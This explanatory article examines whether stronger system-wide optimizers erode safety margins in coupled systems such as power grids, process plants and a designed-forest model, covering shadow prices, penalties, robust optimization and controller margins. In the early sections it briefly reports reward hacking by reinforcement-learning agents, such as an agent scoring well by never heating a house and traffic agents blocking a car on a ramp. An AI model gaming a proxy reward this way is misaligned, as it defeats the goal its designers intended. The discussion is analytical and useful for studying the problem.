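# Do stronger system-wide optimizers erode local safety margins in coupled physical systems?

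## What is a local safety margin, and how can a system-wide optimizer use it up?

In a coupled physical system, an action at one point changes conditions at others. Starting a generator in one town changes the current in power lines a hundred miles away. In a building, heat leaks between rooms, and all the rooms share one boiler. On a road network, a longer green light on one street lengthens the queue on the next. Operators often run such systems with a system-wide optimizer, a program or learned controller that chooses actions across the whole system to improve one total, such as cost, energy use or travel time.

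A system's total performance can improve while one part of it gets worse. A grid can save money by loading a cheap line more heavily, and a building can save fuel by letting a corner room run cold. One worry is that more capable system-wide optimizers will take more of these savings, until they push some line or room past a limit that a less capable optimizer would have stayed within.

### Coupling, limits and objectives

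Coupling is easy to see in electricity, because power divides among all the paths open to it. Hedman's lecture slides on electricity prices, *Summer Tutorial* (2025), use the example of three towns, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by identical lines. If a plant at A sends one megawatt (MW, a unit of power) to C, two-thirds of it takes the direct line and one-third goes through B. In one case, the line from A to C is full, C needs one more megawatt, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) costs $50 at A, $70 at B and $100 at C. The cheapest way to supply it is to turn the plant at A down by one megawatt and the plant at B up by two, for a net cost of $90 an hour. An operator who looked only at B would see no reason to do this.

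A local limit is a bound on a quantity at one place, such as the current in one power line or the temperature in one room. Power lines need limits because current heats the metal. According to Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing*, a hot conductor expands and sags, sometimes into trees, and enough heat would melt it. *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation from the US grid-reliability body ReliabilityFirst, defines system operating limits to cover voltage and stability as well as heat, both before and after a sudden equipment failure. The limits for conditions after a failure reflect the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component.

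The objective is the total that the optimizer improves. Designers can include something they care about in the objective or write it as a constraint, a condition that every plan must meet. They can also leave it out, carelessly or on purpose. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) lists such omissions among the ways of misspecifying values. For example, the designer of a heating controller that minimizes the fuel bill might require at least 18°C in every bedroom, add a charge to the bill for each degree of cold, or forget the bedrooms. The same algorithm will heat the house differently in each case.

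The 18°C requirement is a hard limit, which the optimizer may not break for any gain elsewhere. The charge per degree creates a soft limit, which the optimizer may exceed at a stated penalty. Engineers sometimes enforce a hard limit with a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action and blocks or alters any that would break the limit. For example, a safety filter could block any command to close the last open valve on a boiler.

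Some controllers learn their behavior through reinforcement learning (RL), in which engineers train a controller, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. An agent for a building might try thousands of thermostat schedules in a simulator and gradually favor those that earn the most. Its training reward is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designers want, and an agent can sometimes earn a high reward without producing that result. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent rewarded for low fuel use could score perfectly by never heating the house.

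### A city with two power plants

A city needs 150 MW. A remote plant supplies power at $20/MWh over a line with a rating of 100 MW. A plant inside the city supplies it at $50/MWh. Let x be the number of megawatts that come over the line, so that the local plant makes up the other 150 − x. Then

cost per hour = 20x + 50(150 − x) = 7,500 − 30x.

Each megawatt shifted from the local plant to the remote one saves $30 an hour, however full the line is. The cheapest plan therefore loads the line to its 100 MW limit, takes the other 50 MW from the local plant and costs $4,500 an hour. With an unlimited line, the city would take all 150 MW from the remote plant and pay $3,000 an hour. Penn State gives a similar example with plants at $20 and $40. Power engineers call the result out-of-merit dispatch, because an expensive plant runs while a cheap one has spare capacity.

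The line's rating is a binding limit, meaning that the chosen plan reaches it exactly and relaxing it would improve the total. The improvement per unit of relaxation is the limit's shadow price. Here it is $30 per MW per hour, because raising the rating to 101 MW would lower the cost to $4,470. ERCOT's *Align Protocols to Constraint Activation Procedure* (2026), a proposed rule change at the operator of the main Texas grid, uses the same definition and sets the shadow price at zero for any limit that has not been reached. If the city's line were rated at 200 MW, for example, one more megawatt would not lower the cost.

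A shadow price also shows how large a penalty must be to enforce a limit. Suppose the operator makes the rating a soft limit and charges the optimizer for each megawatt above 100. At $40, the plan stays at 100 MW, since each extra megawatt would save $30 and cost $40. At $25, each extra megawatt saves a net $5, so the cheapest plan sends all 150 MW down the line. Electricity markets price line limits in roughly this way. A better optimizer may require a higher penalty to keep it within the limit.

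### Where the margin lies

A power line's rating is a calculated limit, and a line rated at 100 MW does not break at 101 MW. According to *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), by the US federal energy regulator FERC, engineers assume some weather and calculate how much power can flow while the conductor stays below its maximum operating temperature. Most equipment can also carry more than its normal load for a short time without damage, so lines have a second, emergency rating for a fixed period. Under the definition FERC adopted, the emergency rating may assume an acceptable loss of equipment life. Damage in such a case is gradual, so "the failure point" is a useful simplification.

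Engineers disagree about what "safety margin" means. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls the term "fuzzy" and records two uses. The narrow use covers only the distance from the limit to failure, while the broader one also includes the distance from the present operating point to the limit. The broader use suits the question here, so the safety margin is the whole distance from a system's operating point to the point at which damage or failure begins.

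To put numbers on this, suppose that the city's line would begin to fail at 125 MW.

| Power over the line (MW) | Local plant (MW) | Cost per hour | Distance to the 100 MW limit | Safety margin (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | $5,100 | 20 below | 45 |
| 95 | 55 | $4,650 | 5 below | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | $4,500 | at the limit | 25 |
| 110 | 40 | $4,200 | 10 above | 15 |
| 125 | 25 | $3,750 | 25 above | 0 |

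A cautious operator who runs the line at 80 MW has a margin of 45 MW. An optimizer that moves the flow to 100 MW saves $600 an hour and uses up 20 MW of that margin without breaking any rule. Nuclear licensing works on the same principle: the Nuclear Energy Agency notes that calculated results may generally be arbitrarily close to the acceptance criterion, provided that they do not exceed it. The remaining 25 MW protects the line, but it is only as reliable as the calculation behind the rating. The cost falls by the same $30 per megawatt throughout the table, with no change at 100 or 125 MW.

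Operators who want more protection can keep a back-off, a deliberate distance between the operating target and the limit, to absorb error and disturbance. Aiming for 95 MW costs the city $150 an hour, five times the shadow price. Nuclear plants use several such distances, one after another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* illustrates them with the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. As the temperature rises, it reaches an alarm setting, then the limit for normal operation, then the setting at which automatic safety systems start, and finally the safety limit. The gaps give operators time to respond to an alarm and safety systems time to act.

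All of this assumes that the failure point lies above the limit, which is not always true. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout, found that three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed within 36 minutes, at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, because each touched a tree that the lines' owner had let grow too tall. The line at 44% had no margin, even though more than half its rated capacity was unused. Because the lines were coupled, each loss pushed more power onto those that remained.

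### Three claims in one

The worry about system-wide optimizers runs together three statements, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. An optimum rests on its limits.
2. A stronger optimizer uses more of the available margin.
3. A stronger optimizer crosses limits that a weaker one kept.

An optimum rests on its limits for mathematical reasons, however powerful the optimizer is. A clerk working by hand would also load the city's line to 100 MW. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example from outside engineering, in which an agent runs a restaurant and trades the number of meals against customer satisfaction. Every optimum lies on the edge of what is feasible, and for some ways of weighing the two goals it lies at a corner where the agent gives up satisfaction entirely. However, an optimum need not touch every limit. In Hedman's triangle, the line from A to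 C is full at 60 MW, while the other two lines have 5 and 10 MW to spare.

Whether a stronger optimizer uses more of the margin has to be measured. A stronger optimizer finds better-scoring actions because it has more computation, better information, finer control or more things it can control. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use a similar idea called optimization power, the range of behaviors that an agent can effectively search. Suppose the city's flow meter can be wrong by 10 MW, so a careful controller must aim for 90 MW to keep the true flow from passing 100 MW. With a meter accurate to within 2 MW, it can aim for 98 MW, which saves $240 an hour and uses another 8 MW of margin, but the true flow still never passes 100 MW. Better information can also have the opposite effect. FERC warns that a fixed rating may overstate what a line can carry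 on days hotter than the engineers assumed, and a controller with an up-to-date rating would load the line less.

People also drift toward safety limits without an optimizer. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from whole organizations drifting steadily toward the boundary of safe operation under pressure to cut costs. In his account of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, separate departments each economized on their own part and nobody saw the combined effect. A system-wide optimizer does consider the parts together, which might help, but only with effects its designers included in the model.

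The statement about crossing limits is the most serious of the three, because a crossing uses up part of the 25 MW between the rating and failure, and tests on a weaker optimizer would have given no warning. It is also the most conditional, because a stronger optimizer is not enough to cause a crossing. In the two-plant problem, a better solver still stops at 100 MW if the rating is a hard limit and the meter is accurate. For a crossing to happen, the penalty must also be too low, a measurement must be faulty, or the objective must leave out a limit.

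Suppose that an optimizer's score is within ε of a plan's true value for every plan it could choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that the plan with the best score is then at most 2ε worse than the best plan, since the score can overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best one by ε. If the city's model misstates hourly costs by no more than $50, even a perfect optimizer loses at most $100 an hour to the error. But an error that looks small on the plans people have tested may be much larger on plans that only an optimizer would reach. The bound also does nothing to keep the line from failing if the true value, like the score, leaves out the line's limit.

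When an optimizer's objective omits a limit, the harm can appear late. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes trade-offs that are worthwhile at first but become counterproductive as optimization continues, provided that the neglected quantity can fall far enough to do real damage. For example, turning down the heat in a spare room by a few degrees saves fuel and does no harm, but turning it down too far freezes the pipes. A weak controller might stop before then because it can't find a further improvement.

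Pan and colleagues found behavior of this kind in a traffic simulation. They wanted short commutes but trained agents to raise the average speed of the cars. Agents with small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway. Agents with larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left the people in the car stuck. However, the outcome the researchers wanted got worse for only five of the nine mismatched rewards they tested.

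## Why does an optimal plan leave so little room for error?

In the two-plant city, the cheapest plan loads the power line to exactly its 100 MW rating, so a small error in the rating or the flow meter can put the line over its limit. Larger systems have this weakness in many places because the best plan usually reaches several limits at once.

### Why the best plan lies at a corner

Engineers write many planning problems as linear programs. Solving one means finding values for a set of variables that minimize or maximize a weighted sum, such as total cost, within limits. Each limit is a fixed number that another weighted sum of the variables must not exceed, or must not fall below.

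With two variables, the allowed plans fill a polygon, and each side is a limit. The objective improves at a steady rate in one direction, wherever the plan starts. Moving a plan in that direction improves it until it reaches a side. Moving along that side usually improves it further, until it reaches a corner, where two limits bind. With n variables, this process ends where n limits bind. If two corners tie for best, every plan on the edge between them is equally good.

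Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small example in *Robust Linear Optimization*. A company makes two drugs, DrugI and DrugII, from an active agent that it extracts from two raw materials, RawI and RawII. A program calculates how much of each material to buy and how much of each drug to make, within limits on money, storage, labor and equipment. The drugs also can't contain more of the agent than the materials supply. Under the most profitable plan, the company buys 438.8 kg of RawII, makes 17,552 packs of DrugI and earns $8,820 on a budget of $100,000.

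This plan has four variables and four binding limits. It spends the whole budget, uses all of the agent, and sets the amounts of RawI and DrugII to zero, the lowest value allowed. The company has labor, equipment and storage to spare because the money runs out first.

Now suppose the agent content of RawII is equally likely to be 2% above or 2% below the expected value. Half the time, the company makes 2% fewer packs than planned, but its profit falls by more than a fifth because it has already paid for the material.

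The same reasoning applies to any binding limit. If the plan puts a quantity exactly at its limit and the error is as likely to be positive as negative, the true value will exceed the limit about half the time. With five binding limits and independent errors, the chance that all five hold is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and with twenty it is less than one in a million.

*Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2012) shows this in a simulation of the Polish grid, with 2,746 connection points and 18 wind farms supplying 20% of the power. The standard method plans generation as if the wind forecast were exact. Under that plan, two lines exceeded their limits half the time, as one would expect if the plan ran them exactly at their limits. Another did so a third of the time, which would fit a plan that ran it slightly below its limit.

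In a coupled system, however, errors are rarely independent. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) splits each line's departure from its planned flow into two parts. One comes from local errors in the wind forecast, and the other from generators across the grid adjusting their output to rebalance supply and demand. A single forecast error changes the flow on many lines through both parts.

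In Hedman's triangle of towns, suppose A and B both send power to C. If a wind farm at A produces 9 MW more than forecast and a plant at B cuts its output by 9 MW to compensate, the line from A to C carries 3 MW more and the line from B to C carries 3 MW less. A shortfall of wind at A does the reverse. If both lines started at their limits, a forecast error in either direction would push one of them over. If the changes in flow on the two lines were independent, both lines would stay within their limits a quarter of the time.

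### Small errors and large violations

A plan that violates a limit half the time might do so only by a trivial amount. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested this in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, using 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs for testing optimization software. Most of the problems come from real applications.

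Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), describes how they ran the test. They first solved each problem with a commercial solver, taking the data as exact. They then decided which coefficients could be wrong. They trusted all those in equations, and any simple fractions in the other constraints, since these probably reflect the problem's structure. They treated the rest, such as −8.598819, as measurements or forecasts. Finally, they changed these uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original solution still satisfied the constraints.

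In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's required value. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's *Robust Optimization* (2009) adds that the violation was over 100% in 6 of those 13, and that it reached 210,000% in a problem called PILOT4. (*Robust linear Optimization* gives the total as 94 problems, but the original paper, the survey and the book all say 90.)

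PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The book examines constraint 372, which requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, the sum has one positive term of about 104,958 and seven negative terms that total about 104,935. The result is 23.4, exactly the required minimum. But a 0.1% error in the negative terms can change their total by about 105, roughly 4.5 times that minimum.

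That worst case assumes every error points the same way. Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%. The solution broke the constraint in half of the sets and fell short by more than 150% of the required value in 18%. They report a mean violation of 125%, which the printed coefficients show is the average over the draws that broke the constraint. The 2002 survey attributes the 450% worst case to errors of 0.01%, but the coefficients give only about 45% at that level, so the book's figure of 0.1% is correct.

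How serious these percentages are depends on what the constraint represents, because that determines whether the shortfall of 105 should be compared with 23.4 or with 105,000. If the 23.4 were a fuel reserve, the plan would empty it and require more fuel than exists. If it were a rounding allowance, the shortfall would not matter. The study also found no violation above 50% in 77 of the 90 problems.

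*Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a guide from the optimization software company Gurobi, notes that in most practical problems a small change in the input causes only a small change in the answer. This is compatible with the NETLIB results because the guide is describing the answer a solver gives after someone corrects the data, whereas an operator who doesn't know the data are wrong carries out the old plan.

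### The price of protection

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's remedy is to solve a different problem, which they call the robust counterpart. The planner first states how wrong each number might be. The solver then looks for the best plan that satisfies every constraint for every combination of errors in that range. In symbols, with x for the plan, c for the costs, A and b for the data in the limits, and U for the set of possible data, the robust counterpart is

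minimize over x the largest value of cᵀx over U, subject to Ax ≤ b for all data in U.

This looks like infinitely many constraints, but it often reduces to a few. Take a single limit, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, where each coefficient aⱼ may be wrong by up to δⱼ. The worst case occurs when every error raises the left side, so the limit becomes

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

The added terms act as a back-off and are largest where the plan relies most on uncertain numbers. The new problem is still a linear program, so its solution still lies at a corner, but of a smaller region. Because the solver uses all the room that remains, the protection comes from the room the planner has removed.

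In the drug example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski allowed the agent content to vary by 0.5% in RawI and 2% in RawII. The robust plan makes nearly the same amount of DrugI from a different material.

| | Most profitable plan | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|
| Material bought | 438.8 kg of RawII | 877.7 kg of RawI |
| Planned output of DrugI (packs) | 17,552 | 17,467 |
| Profit if the data are exact | $8,820 | $8,295 |
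| Profit if the material is as weak as allowed for | about $6,900 | $8,295 |

The robust plan's profit is 6% lower than the profit predicted for the original plan. On average, though, the robust plan earns more, because the original plan makes only about $7,850 once the content of RawII varies. The original plan uses RawII because its agent is 0.05% cheaper, at $9,995 per gram against $10,000 from RawI. RawII is also four times as variable, but the problem assigned no value to steadiness.

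Near-ties of this kind may explain why protecting a plan against errors often worsens its objective only slightly. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that protecting the NETLIB solutions against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem.

The robust antenna design in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's survey gave up more performance to tolerate errors. With exact settings, the optimal design kept stray signal down to 0.018, where the intended signal is about 1, while the robust design allowed 0.065. But when the settings were off by up to 0.1%, the optimal design's stray signal rose to between 97 and 536, while the robust design's barely changed. The data in this case were exact, and the errors arose because the hardware could not reproduce the planned settings precisely.

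Guarding against the worst case in every number can be wasteful. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the planner choose how many coefficients in a constraint may take their worst values together. For a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients, protecting against about 34 of them keeps the chance of a violation below 1%. A constraint with only five needs protection against all five to meet the same limit. Protecting against so few of the 200 works because the errors are assumed to be independent and symmetric, so most of them cancel. That assumption may not hold in a power grid, where one heat wave can raise demand in every town and lower the capacity of every line on the same afternoon.

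Planners can also limit the probability of a violation directly. In one test, *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* set the maximum chance of an overload at 2.27% for each line. The chance rose to as much as 15% when the average wind differed from the forecast by 25%, and to less than 6% when the forecast's spread was off by 25%. In both cases the lines were far safer than under the standard method, but the risk of an overload was several times the planned limit.

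### Controllers that act on estimates

A plan is made once, while a controller keeps measuring and correcting. In one important case, this correction makes small errors harmless.

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard optimal controller for systems described by a linear model. It minimizes a running total of squared deviations from the target plus squared control effort. It assumes access to the system's full state, meaning every quantity that affects what happens next. For a building, this would include the heat stored in the walls.

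A controller's gain margin is how far the real effect of its actions can differ from the modeled effect before the system becomes unstable, meaning that the controller's corrections make deviations grow. An LQR controller keeps the system stable as long as its actions have more than half the modeled effect, with no upper limit, and it also tolerates a substantial lag. These guarantees hold for every LQR design in continuous time. Digital controllers, which act at intervals, lose some of this protection, but only a little when the intervals are short.

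Sensors rarely measure the full state, so the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller adds an estimator, the Kalman filter, which infers the hidden quantities from noisy measurements. If the model is correct, the estimator and the regulator are each optimal for their own task, and the combination is optimal too. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the combination has no guaranteed margins.

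He proved this with a system of two variables that is unstable without control. Let m be the true strength of the control action divided by its modeled strength, so that m = 1 when the model is right. One condition for stability is

m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here q is the weight on performance relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances that the designer assumes. When q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable if the control action is about 6% stronger than modeled. When both are 100, the tolerance is 0.7%, and when both are 10,000, it is 0.01%. The margin can become arbitrarily small, even though each controller is optimal for its own q and σ.

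The estimator is the weak point because it relies on the model to predict the effect of each control action. When the real action is stronger than the model assumes, the regulator responds to a wrong estimate of the system's state. An LQR controller uses the true state, so it corrects the mistake at the next moment.

Doyle's formula comes closest of the results here to supporting the worry about system-wide optimizers, since asking for more performance shrinks the margin. But the designer sets q, and a more powerful algorithm given the same q would find the same controller. Individual LQG controllers can also still have good margins, and Doyle concluded that designers must test each one. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which makes it rely less on the model. This makes the estimates somewhat less accurate, but in many systems it recovers much of the LQR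 margin.

### Forests built to survive fire

Doyle later worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on systems designed to withstand a known hazard. Their *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses a simple model of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. Sparks fall more often in some parts of the grid than in others, and the designer knows the probabilities.

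If trees grow at random, the yield rises with density up to a critical point. Beyond it, most of the trees join into one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly everything. Carlson and Doyle achieved much higher yields, above 0.9, by adding one tree at a time wherever it raised the expected yield most. This produced a dense forest divided by firebreaks into compact patches, with smaller patches where sparks are more common.

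Fires in the designed forest are much smaller on average than in a random forest of the same density. But a single tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. And if sparks begin to fall evenly across the grid, they often hit the large patches that the designer left undivided because sparks seldom landed there. A random forest has neither problem, since its layout never depended on where sparks would fall. Carlson and Doyle call the designed state highly optimized tolerance, meaning that it is robust to the hazards it was designed for and very sensitive to others. They stress that the model does not represent any real system, and mention power grids and computer networks only as systems with similar features.

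*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) shows that an optimal plan produces a heavy tail of large fires even when the firebreaks are perfect and the spark probabilities are right. The paper solves a continuous version of the model exactly. In two dimensions, the best patch size is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local probability of a spark, so a region where sparks are 1,000 times rarer should have patches 100 times larger. With this sizing, raising the size threshold a hundredfold makes fires above it only about 1,000 times rarer, whereas under a bell curve they would practically never happen.

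They traced the disasters to the objective of maximizing average yield, under which losing the whole forest is exactly twice as bad as losing half. They replaced average yield with a risk-averse score, (1 − s)^α/α, where s is the fraction burned. Setting α = 1 gives average yield, and lower values put more weight on large losses. At α = −3, losing 90% of the forest lowers the score about 143 times as much as losing half, compared with 1.8 times under average yield.

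On a grid of 128 by 128, the ordinary objective gave a mean yield of 0.904. The risk-averse designs eliminated total losses but lowered the mean yield to 0.900 at α = −3 (0.4% less) and 0.888 at α = −5 (1.8% less). Newman and colleagues warn that the reduction could be larger in other models. They also conjectured, but did not test, that their designs would be more robust to broken firebreaks and unexpected sparks because the largest patches are smaller.

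### Optimization or the objective?

The forest comes close to a controlled comparison, since the designer has the same freedom to place firebreaks under both objectives and only one of them leads to ruin. In the NETLIB problems, solvers also found both fragile and robust plans, depending on what the planner had written into the problem. On this evidence, most of the fragility comes from what the objective and the constraints leave out. LQR also supports this, because it has large stability margins even though its objective doesn't include them.

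Optimization itself also reduces the room for error, which is easiest to see in a structure. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed the stiffest possible arm of thin bars for a fixed total weight and one expected load. A stray force only 1% as large as that load, applied elsewhere, made the arm give way 17 times as much as the full load did. The bars that would have resisted the stray force carried none of the expected load, so the solver removed them. A less thorough designer might have left some in by accident. When they included small stray forces in the problem, the new arm was just 0.24% less stiff under the expected load.

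Optimization therefore tends to remove whatever safety margins the problem doesn't explicitly require. In a linear program, once a solver has found the best corner of the feasible region, a more powerful solver could remove more margin only if the problem were larger, for example with more generators to control or more bars to rearrange.

Robustness sacrificed little performance in these cases, but in every one the designers knew what kind of error to expect, whether a weak raw material, a stray force or a large fire. A robust plan carries no guarantee against errors outside the range the planner stated, and the solver will use up any slack that would have helped with them. Giving up optimization is a poor answer, since the random forest has no special weakness and still burns more. Carlson and Doyle describe a common engineering compromise, backing off from the peak and accepting a somewhat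 lower yield. In their model, this means planting fewer trees than the optimum calls for, with many of the empty squares in the area where sparks fall most often.

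## Why might a stronger optimizer cross a limit that a weaker one respected?

A stronger optimizer could push the city's power line past its rating if it controls more equipment or can find plans that a weaker one misses.

### When a penalty stops working

A penalty of $40 an hour for each megawatt of overload keeps the two-plant city's line at its 100 MW rating, because replacing a megawatt from the $50 local plant with one from the $20 remote plant saves only $30 an hour.

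Now the optimizer gains control of a second remote plant, which can supply the whole city at $5/MWh. Each megawatt from this plant saves $45, or $5 if it incurs the $40 penalty, so the cheapest plan sends all 150 MW down the line. That plan costs $2,750 an hour, including $2,000 in penalties, while the cheapest plan within the rating costs $3,000. The line begins to fail at 125 MW, but the penalty stays at $40 per megawatt beyond that point.

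The flow also depends on how much cheap power is available. If the new plant could supply only 120 MW, the flow would stop at 120 MW, because any further power would come from the $20 plant and save less than the penalty. If the new plant could supply only 60 MW, the flow would stay at the line's rating, because all of the cheap power would already fit and an overload would again save only $30 per megawatt.

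New equipment can also reduce the incentive to exceed the line's limit. Suppose the optimizer instead gains a 50 MW battery inside the city that supplies power at $25/MWh. The battery replaces the local plant, so each extra megawatt-hour sent over the line saves only $5.

| What the optimizer controls | Cheapest plan within the rating (per hour) | Shadow price of the rating (per MW per hour) | Flow with a $40 penalty (MW) |
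|---|---|---|---|
| The original two plants | $4,500 | $30 | 100 |
| Those plants and the $5 remote plant | $3,000 | $45 | 150 |
| Those plants and the battery | $3,250 | $5 | 100 |
| All of these | $1,750 | $20 | 100 |

Every addition makes the optimizer stronger and cuts the city's costs, but an overload occurs only when the cheap remote plant is the sole addition. The shadow price here is the cost of the most expensive power still running in the city minus the cost of the cheapest power still available outside it. New options outside the city can raise this difference, and new options inside can lower it. The stronger optimizer crosses the limit if the difference rises above the penalty.

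The balance can also change within a day. An optimizer with both the battery and the $5 plant would keep the line at 100 MW until the battery ran out. The shadow price would then rise from $20 to $45, and the optimizer would overload the line.

### How large must a penalty be?

The same condition holds for many limits at once. Let f(x) be the cost of a plan x, and write each limit as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. With soft limits, the optimizer solves

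minimize f(x) + ρ₁ max(0, g₁(x)) + … + ρₘ max(0, gₘ(x)),

where ρᵢ is the penalty for each unit by which the plan exceeds limit i. Engineers call the penalties exact if they lead to the same plan as hard limits would. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) restates the standard result for controllers that plan over time: the best plan under hard limits is also a best plan under the penalties, provided that each ρᵢ is at least as large as the highest shadow price of limit i. If the two are equal, there may be ties. With a penalty of exactly $30, the original city would pay the same for any flow between 100 and 150 MW. The penalty therefore needs to be higher than the shadow price.

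In a linear program, relaxing a limit by one more unit saves no more than the previous unit did. So if the first megawatt of overload costs more than it saves, every further megawatt does too.

Problems with on/off decisions can lack this property, so a stronger search alone may be enough to cause a crossing. Suppose the local plant also costs $1,000 an hour to keep running, whatever its output. With the original two plants and the $40 penalty, raising the flow from 100 to 101 MW saves $30 in generation but adds $40 in penalties, so the hourly cost rises by $10. Raising it to 150 MW lets the operator shut the local plant down, which lowers the total from $5,500 to $5,000, including $2,000 in penalties. An optimizer that tries only small adjustments would stop at 100 MW, since each step beyond it makes the plan worse. With the same equipment, one that also tests plans with a plant shut down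 would find the cheaper plan and overload the line.

The size of the overload also depends on the shape of the penalty. Some designers charge for the square of the overload, so the first small overload adds very little to the bill. If the charge were $1 times the square of the overload in megawatts, a shadow price of $30 would lead to an overload of 15 MW, and a shadow price of $45 would lead to 22.5 MW. This penalty never keeps the line within its rating, but it prevents the jump to 150 MW.

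A large enough penalty can keep an optimizer within a limit, but designers generally don't know in advance how large it must be, so they adjust it by trial and error. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan a short time ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) notes that an exact penalty for such a controller must exceed the largest shadow price over every starting condition it could face.

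*Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) shows how to calculate a cautious lower bound on the penalty for a simplified controller. With a large enough penalty, the controller breaks a limit only when no plan could satisfy all of them. But if the penalty is too large, the solver can no longer detect differences in the original objective. In the city, the controller would then choose among safe plans with little regard to cost. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* also warns that a very large penalty can do harm. Grid operators face the same choice when they set penalties for overloaded lines.

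A penalty can therefore be adequate for years and then fail without anyone changing it. A calculation of the largest shadow price covers only the equipment in the model at the time, so an operator needs to repeat it after connecting a cheap new plant.

### Better control and smaller back-offs

A stronger controller can also reduce the safety margin by being more accurate. Industrial plants often make the most money at one of their limits, so engineers design them to run there. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, describes a gas well in which a pressure below 170 bar may damage the reservoir. To maximize production, the operator requests a fully open feed valve. Simple feedback controllers then close the valve just enough to stay within whichever limit is reached first, such as the minimum well pressure or the top speed of a compressor.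 Skogestad recommends controlling this bottleneck tightly, with the smallest possible back-off from the limit.

Some back-off is still necessary because disturbances move the process around its target. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, advises adding one wherever a limit is hard. A common rule makes it a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely a quantity varies around its average:

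target = limit − α × standard deviation.

Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, use α = 2 for 95% confidence and suggest higher values for hard limits. They applied the rule to an evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling off solvent. The product must reach a concentration of at least 35%, and going higher wastes money. Without disturbances, the plant would run at exactly 35% and earn $693 an hour.

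With random disturbances and a good controller, the best target was 35.26% and the profit was $635. Without the controller, the target had to rise to 39.75%, and the plant lost $415 an hour. The limit's shadow price was about $229 an hour per percentage point, so a back-off of 0.26 points should cost about $60, close to the actual $59.

More powerful equipment can have the same effect. In another example, Nabil and colleagues used a controller to hold a weight on a spring as close as possible to a limit on its position. When they raised the maximum force the controller could apply from 15 to 18 newtons, the back-off from that limit fell from 0.36 m to 0.17 m.

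Suppose disturbances make the flow on the city's line vary around its target with a standard deviation of 5 MW, and a better controller halves this. The operator uses a back-off of two standard deviations in both cases.

| | Ordinary controller | Better controller |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the flow (MW) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Back-off (MW) | 10 | 5 |
| Target flow (MW) | 90 | 95 |
| Average cost per hour | $4,800 | $4,650 |
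| Share of time above the 100 MW rating | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Peak flow after a sudden 32 MW surge (MW) | 122 | 127 |

If the variation follows a bell curve, the line exceeds its rating equally often under both controllers, but the typical overload is half as large under the better one. So on ordinary days the line is slightly safer and the city saves $150 an hour.

Unlike ordinary variation, the surge comes from an event such as the sudden loss of a plant, and neither controller can react in time to reduce it. The line peaks at 122 MW and survives if it starts at 90 MW, but if it starts at 95 MW, it passes 125 MW and begins to fail. The operator gave up 5 MW of margin because ordinary variation had fallen, but that margin had also protected the line against surges.

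A better controller might also reduce the surge. If it halved the surge, the flow would peak at 111 MW, well below the peak under the ordinary controller. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether the better controller also handles rare, large disturbances better, or only the everyday ones that engineers used to set the back-off.

A smaller back-off also makes the system depend more on the controller. If the better controller failed and the standard deviation returned to 5 MW, a line with a target of 95 MW would exceed its rating about 16% of the time. A controller failure would affect the evaporator more. Its back-offs imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 points with the controller and 2.4 without it. If the controller failed with the target still at 35.26%, the product would fall below 35% nearly half the time.

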